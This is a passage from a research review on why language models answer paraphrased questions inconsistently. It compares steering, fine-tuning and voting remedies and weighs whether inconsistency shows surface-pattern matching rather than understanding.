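| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 22.0 → 16.2 | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 26.4 → 20.1 | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 15.8 → 13.8 | 69.7% → 73.5% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 15.1 → 16.3 | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 13.9 → 13.2 | 80.2% → 82.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 4.5 → 3.5 | 94.2% → 95.1% |

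Llama-3.1-8B improved the most, but RoParQ contains only questions that Llama had answered inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent. Mistral and Qwen, whose answers weren't used to choose the questions, improved only slightly, and Mistral became less consistent on mathematics.

It is also unclear how much the training contributed, because only the trained models got a prompt that told them to paraphrase first. Giving the untrained models the same prompt would show how much of the change came from the prompt.

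### How the methods compare with steering

The table gives the main result for each method. All of them except self-paraphrasing and voting require access to the model's weights. Steering uses that access to change activations while the model runs.

| Method and models | Data needed | Access to weights | Running cost | Measured gain | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | 500 prompt pairs per task; LF-Steering also needs correct answers | Yes, but doesn't change them | Almost none for SCS; an autoencoder for LF-Steering | Standard deviation across instructions on RobustBOOLQ: 10.6 → 5.1 (SCS) or 3.4 (LF-Steering) | Little effect on some tasks; may push towards one answer |
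| Consistency and accuracy loss (MedGemma-4B) | 500 question pairs with correct answers | Yes | Almost none | Flip rate: 14.6% → 4.4% | Always "yes" without the accuracy loss |
| Flip-Flop Consistency (two 3B models) | Questions in 4 to 15 templates, no correct answers | Yes | Almost none | Pairwise agreement: up 12 to 14 points | Reinforces wrong majorities |
| Group similarity rewards (Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval) | Questions and paraphrases; correct answers help | Yes | None beyond retrieval | Judged consistency: up 6 to 24 points | Can reinforce shared errors |
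| RoParQ training (three models, 4B to 8B) | Paraphrased questions with correct answers | Yes | Longer outputs | Standard deviation: from 6 points lower to 1 point higher | Llama lost 5 points of accuracy on mathematics |
| Self-paraphrasing (seven models) | None | No | Longer outputs | Consistency not measured; more right answers in six models | More wrong guesses |
| Voting (13 models) | Paraphrases of each new question | No | Over nine answers per GSM8K question | Consistency not measured; accuracy on GSM8K 2 to 5 points above the average paraphrase | Reinforces wrong majorities |

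Most of these figures come from different models, tests and measures, so the sizes of the gains don't show which method is best. A ten-point drop in the flip rate on yes-or-no questions isn't comparable to a seven-point drop in the standard deviation of accuracy.

Two comparisons, each within one model, favour training. In the SCS study, ordinary fine-tuning made Llama-2-7B-Chat more consistent than steering did on all five datasets. In MedGemma-4B, LoRA training reduced flips by 70%, while setting Feature 3818 to zero, a method closely related to steering, reduced them by 31%. But the two MedGemma results come from different sets of questions, and the flip rate on the LoRA test set is based on only 158 questions.

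Neither SCS nor Flip-Flop Consistency needs a set of correct answers. Flip-Flop Consistency has better evidence of carrying over to other tasks, though only in a model with 3 billion parameters. Steering is still quicker to set up and easier to switch off. Someone without access to a model's weights can't use steering or these training methods, but can use voting or change the prompt.

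## Does inconsistency show that a model matches surface patterns instead of understanding?

When a model gives conflicting answers to equivalent questions, Faghih and colleagues write, it becomes doubtful whether the model captures their meaning or relies on superficial cues. The argument behind that doubt runs as follows:

1. Someone who understands a question gives the same answer to all its paraphrases.
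2. Language models often give different answers to paraphrases.
3. So language models don't understand the questions. They respond to form, meaning the particular words and their order.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. At most, they show that a model fails to understand the questions on which its answers change. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the original and majority answers differed on only 3.1% of questions. A model can also answer inconsistently because it doesn't know a fact, which is a different failing from responding only to a question's form.

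### Versions of the argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known case against understanding in language models, and it doesn't mention inconsistency. It defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers want to achieve with them, and understanding as recovering the intent behind an expression. A model trained only to predict text is given expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it can't learn the relation.

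They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns to predict one islander's replies and then answers in that islander's place. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", and when she asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it can't help.

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment notices which words occur in similar contexts, so it might well give paraphrased questions the same answer without knowing what a coconut is. If Bender and Koller are right, even a perfectly consistent text-only model wouldn't understand anything. Their argument covers only models trained purely on text. MedGemma-4B also learned from images and still gave opposite answers about fluid in the same X-ray, so training on images doesn't by itself make a model consistent.

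In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models use the meaning of their instructions. They trained several models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a few examples and more than 30 instruction templates. The models often learned just as fast with misleading or irrelevant instructions as with helpful ones, and the choice of answer words mattered more than the meaning of the instructions. This is good evidence that those models largely ignored the instructions. But the training examples already showed them what to do, and a person given worked examples might also ignore a nonsensical instruction. The evidence was mixed for instruction-tuned models given no training examples.

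Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, come closest to making the argument from inconsistency. They start from the philosopher Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways. They infer that a system that genuinely understands language should respond consistently to different expressions for the same thing. They tested GPT-3.5 on paraphrases it had written itself, so that it couldn't fail just because someone else had counted two wordings as equivalent when it would not.

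One set of 117 questions asked who won a given medal in Olympic downhill skiing. Two runs of the original wording gave the same answer 88.9% of the time, but the original and the paraphrase did so only 61.5% of the time. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding depends on form.

All 117 questions used one template, so the 61.5% rests on a single paraphrase of a single sentence. GPT-3.5 also got fewer than 38% of these questions right, so many of its answers may have been guesses. Ohmer and colleagues object that if the model had considered many names about equally likely, repeating the same prompt would have produced more varied answers. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.2, a setting that magnifies small preferences:

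ratio of probabilities when sampling = (original ratio)^(1/0.2) = (original ratio)⁵

Suppose the answer depends on one token, and one name is twice as likely as its only rival. At this temperature it becomes 32 times as likely, and two runs agree 94% of the time. But a two-to-one preference is a margin of only 0.7, which a rewording could easily reverse. So runs of an identical prompt can agree often even when the preference is weak.

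### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare models' answers to different kinds of question about one concept. They describe a person's or model's interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. An exam can test human understanding with a few questions, S, if

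f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere, for every f that a human might hold

This works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers all the questions in S correctly but still misinterprets the concept in other cases, so passing the exam doesn't show that the model understands the concept.

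Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to write lines that rhymed. The models' error rate for recognising examples was 27.5%, which the paper reports as 55% because it doubles the rate so that pure guessing scores 100%.

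In another test, a model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. Without the doubling, the two answers conflicted in 11% of cases overall, from 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Like flips, these are contradictions within one model, but they are between answers to two different tasks.

The comparison with people is the weak point in Mancoridis and colleagues' argument, because they didn't measure how people perform on the same tasks. Instead, they present examples of errors that they believe nobody who understood the concept would make. Students sometimes recite a definition they can't apply. To allow for this, Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to classify several examples correctly before crediting them with the concept, but performance on further examples was only modestly better.

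Some newer models fail in a way that doesn't look like surface matching. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions that the researchers had altered to be wrong. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a wrong definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. In one case, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 filled in the missing part of a definition in its reasoning, then approved the incomplete version. It seems to have judged the complete definition instead of the one it was given. According to the study, people would also find some of these omissions hard to spot.

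### Do people answer paraphrases alike?

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) says that logically equivalent phrasings would produce identical behaviour in a "perfect world model". People who understand a question can fall short of this reasonable ideal in several ways. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star can understand questions about both and answer them differently. Someone who doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time. People also make slips. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* describes experiments by Gleitman and Gleitman in which people's interpretations of three-noun compounds reflected their grasp of grammar but also the limits of their memory and attention.

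So the first premise holds only for someone who understands the question, knows the answer, recognises that the paraphrases mean the same thing and makes no slip. A changed answer shows that at least one of these conditions failed, but not which one.

Survey respondents often answer differently when a question is reworded. More people say that a government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it, even though the two policies are the same. Few would conclude that the respondents don't understand English. These are matters of opinion, however, and "forbid" may sound harsher, so people might be much more consistent about facts, such as the names of capital cities.

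*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares how people and models rate the morality of actions in short scenarios and in reworded versions of them. The average ratings of people and models were nearly identical on the original scenarios. People's ratings of the reworded scenarios had a correlation of only 0.54 with their ratings of the originals, while the correlations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much higher.

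The rewordings were small edits that substantially changed the meaning, so the ratings should have changed too. The result therefore doesn't show that the GPT models were more consistent than people. The models' ratings stayed closer to those of scenarios that used nearly the same words but described different actions. This is stronger evidence for surface matching than a changed answer about an obscure fact, because a missing fact can't explain it. But this is only one test, about moral judgements, and both GPT models are now old.

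Comparing people and models on true paraphrases is difficult. A person who sees two wordings in a row will probably notice that they mean the same thing and repeat the first answer, whereas a model that gets them in separate conversations has no record of its first answer. Researchers would have to give the wordings to different people or leave a long gap between them. They would also have to record answers from people and models in a comparable form. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) collected probabilities from its models but only a choice between two answers from its human participants, so someone who leans 55 to 45 towards an answer looks the same as someone who is certain.

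Without a human flip rate for factual and mathematical questions, it is hard to judge how strongly a flip suggests that a model only matches surface patterns. Suppose a system that only matched surface patterns would flip on 40% of questions. If people who understand the questions flip on 5%, a flip is eight times as likely from that system as from a person, but if they flip on 20%, it is only twice as likely.

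### Knowledge or a lucky guess?

If a model answers a question correctly in some wordings and not others, it may know the answer but retrieve it unreliably, as Faghih and colleagues suggest, or it may have guessed correctly once or twice. We can't tell which from the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording, but control questions could help us distinguish the two.

The controls would have answers that the model can't know, such as the birthplaces of invented people, assigned at random from a list of real cities. They should use the same wordings as the real questions. Let A be the share of real questions that the model gets right in at least one wording, g the same share for the controls, and K the share of real questions whose answers the model knows well enough to give at least once. Then

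A = K + (1 − K)g, so K = (A − g) / (1 − g)

If A is 60% and g is 20%, the model has learned the answers to half the questions. If g is 50%, it has learned only 20% of them. The formula assumes that guessing works equally well on both sets. That assumption would be wrong if the real people mostly came from large, easily guessed cities.

The distribution of a model's answers across wordings is also evidence of whether it knows a fact. If a model answers twenty wordings of a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" twelve times, "Sydney" five times and "Melbourne" three times, it is more likely to know the answer than if the counts were seven, seven and six. One could also ask for Australia's largest city, to check whether the model generally favours the word "Canberra". If "Canberra" is the most common answer there too, the first result is only weak evidence that the model knows the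 capital.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies shows that unreliable retrieval occurs, but it can't show how often this explains why commercial models change their answers when a question is reworded.

### Do models represent meaning separately from wording?

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that models' middle layers had similar activations for equivalent inputs in different languages, even when the inputs had hardly any words in common. We wouldn't expect this if models only matched surface patterns. The logit lens showed that these activations were close to words in the model's dominant training language, such as English, even when the input was in another language. Models that process images or audio showed a similar pattern.

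The study also used English to change the activations, and this could steer the model's output even when the input wasn't in English. The similarity therefore affects the output and isn't just a by-product.

These findings complicate the conclusion of Ohmer and colleagues, who also tested translations and took GPT-3.5's inconsistency across languages as a sign that it lacks shared representations of meaning. A model can have such representations and still answer differently in different languages, so we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has them.

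The best evidence on differently worded prompts in one language comes from code generation. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, every prompt described a programming task and ended with the same neutral text. After a model had processed the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from the activations at the shared ending. They then steered the model toward a new task by adding its average activations for that task minus its average activations for the original one. When this worked, a model asked to add up a number's digits, for example, wrote a program that multiplied them instead. Steering worked less often when the prompts described the task in different words, but it still worked most of the time.

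A stricter experiment used operations such as squaring or doubling. To compute the change for "squaring", for example, the researchers used prompts that differed from the target prompt in wording, programming language and the calculation that squaring was applied to. They counted a transplant as successful only if the resulting program passed tests of what it computed.

| Model | Successful transplants out of 160 |
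|---|---|
| RWKV7-13.3B | 111 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 |

Random changes and changes for the wrong operation never produced the target program. Something that corresponds to "squaring" therefore carries over between prompts with different wordings, which is hard to explain if the models respond only to form. But the success rates, from 30% to 69%, show that the representation isn't fully independent of context. The researchers had selected most of these models for retaining task information well at the end of the prompt. Interventions at the same place largely failed in another model, Mistral-Small-3.2, perhaps because it keeps the information elsewhere.

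### Why a shared representation may not decide the answer

A model can represent two paraphrases almost identically and still answer them differently. Suppose its final vector has just two entries, one for the meaning and one for a detail of the wording, and the margin is

m = 0.02 × meaning + 1 × wording

| | Meaning | Wording | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
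| Paraphrase | 10 | −0.5 | −0.3 | No |

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.995, and a probe could read the shared meaning from either. But the answer is calculated with fifty times as much weight on the wording as on the meaning, so it flips. Researchers therefore need an intervention such as activation patching to show that a model uses a shared representation to answer. Even if the model does use it, other parts of the activations may override it on some prompts.

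*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar mismatch on a task without paraphrases. When 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, they named fewer internal states than people do. Yet sparse autoencoders for two Gemma models contained features for the relevant categories of property, so the networks seem to have had information that didn't fully show in their answers. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), other research has found that models encoded the information they needed for tasks but failed because they relied on prior associations.

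The programming study shows that this can also happen when a model has the right operation but produces the wrong result. RWKV7-13.3B failed 49 of the 160 transplant tests, but in 48 of those failures the program visibly attempted the intended operation and got it wrong.

Models that behave similarly can also be organised differently inside. The same researchers trained two kinds of small transformer on artificial text, and both made almost equally good predictions. Transplanting a combination of two properties worked 99% of the time in the kind that could look back only eight tokens, but only 9% of the time in the kind that could look back at the whole text. The second kind may store its representation in a different place, but this can't be seen from its predictions.

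### What would successful steering prove?

Steering might make a model's answers both more consistent and more accurate by helping it produce answers it already had. Only that explanation would imply that the model understood the questions all along. Steering could instead push the model towards a default answer, such as "yes", or make it follow the required answer format more often. Each explanation predicts different results on three kinds of question.

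| Test | Recovers a known answer | Pushes towards "yes" | Improves the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can't know | Accuracy stays at chance, with little gain in consistency | More answers are "yes", so consistency rises | More answers are valid, but valid answers are right no more often than chance |
| Questions whose right answer is "no" | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | Total accuracy rises, but accuracy among valid answers doesn't |
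| Free-form answers, graded by meaning | Accuracy rises | No gain, unless there is another default answer | Little or no gain |

Researchers can test steering on questions the model has no way to answer, such as those about invented people or about details a passage leaves out. A steering vector has no correct answer to recover for these questions. If the steered model starts giving the same answer to every wording, some of its consistency on ordinary questions may also come from a default answer. Along with the relabelling test, researchers could separately score equal numbers of questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no. This would make the problem easier to see, because a default answer would raise accuracy on one group and lower it on the other.

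To detect better formatting, researchers can separate two parts of the score:

accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

LF-Steering raised accuracy on RobustBOOLQ from 46.4% to 66.4%. This gain could have come from more valid answers, without any improvement in the model's judgement. Suppose the unsteered model gave a valid answer 70% of the time and 66.4% of those answers were right. It would score 46.5%, close to the published figure. If steering then made every answer valid and the same share were right, the score would rise to 66.4%. Without the real share of valid answers, this is only a possibility.

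The results on the sport questions are harder to explain by a default answer, because LF-Steering made the answers more accurate but slightly less similar. If the model had started naming one popular sport for everyone, its answers should have become more similar. If steering had helped the model recover answers it already knew, that could explain the gain in accuracy, but the answers should also have agreed more often. Steering may have corrected some answers while disrupting others, or changed how the model phrased its answers.

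More than one effect may occur at once, so researchers would need to run all three tests with paraphrases of each question. Clear evidence of recovery would show that the model contained the answer but the original wording failed to bring it out. It wouldn't show understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, because a system can retrieve a stored sentence about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is.

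Failed steering is even weaker evidence that a model matches surface patterns instead of understanding. The vector may point in the wrong direction, or the researchers may have added it in the wrong place, as the result for Mistral-Small-3.2 suggests.

### Could a system be consistent without understanding?

A lookup table that stores the same answer for every wording of a question would be perfectly consistent. Ohmer and colleagues write that even a fully self-consistent model could have mastered each form separately, so their test mainly provides evidence against understanding. GPT-3.5 was more consistent on tasks where it was more accurate, but they suggest this could be just because it had learned the right response to each wording.

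A table that stored an answer for every wording would have to be enormous. If ten parts of a question each have three interchangeable phrasings, the question can be worded in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. A million such questions would need about 59 billion entries, and the table would still fail on any phrasing it didn't include. Consistent answers to new paraphrases are therefore evidence that a model has learned something general about which wordings are equivalent.

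That general rule could still be shallow. A program might replace each word with a standard synonym, put the words in a fixed order and look up the result. It would handle many new paraphrases but might treat "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" as the same sentence. As with steering, a better test therefore combines paraphrases with small edits that change the meaning.

### Which positions remain defensible?

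Someone who holds that understanding requires a connection between words and the world, or between words and a speaker's intent, can deny that text-only models understand, however consistent their answers are. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) replies that critics who demand "grounded meaning" are applying the standards of their own theories of language. It holds that language consists of relations between expressions, which models have learned. The dispute is about what meaning is, which flip rates don't measure.

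A more moderate position accepts that models have knowledge but denies that it is like a person's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes what Yildirim and Paul call "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. This idea fits models that usually answer well but sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded. Because it also fits models that never do this, it needs support from other evidence.

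It is also reasonable to treat understanding as a matter of degree. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the assumption that a system either has a cognitive ability at a human level or lacks it entirely. That assumption can easily lead people to treat one kind of failure as proof that the ability is absent. The paper calls it premature to rule out understanding in language models, which is a weaker claim than saying they have it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) goes further and says that current models have substantial "functional understanding in bounded domains" but lack the understanding that comes from human experience. It recommends asking which tasks a model can perform reliably.

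Treating understanding as a matter of degree is useful only if researchers say what the degrees measure. One dimension is the range of wordings a model can handle. Others are whether it can apply a concept it can define, and whether its answer changes when a small edit changes the question's meaning. A model can do well on one and badly on another. GPT-4.1 solved nearly all the GSM8K problems in at least one wording but only 70% in every wording. Faulty paraphrases may account for part of that gap, but the percentage of school mathematics that the model "understands" still depends on how much variation in wording it is required to handle.
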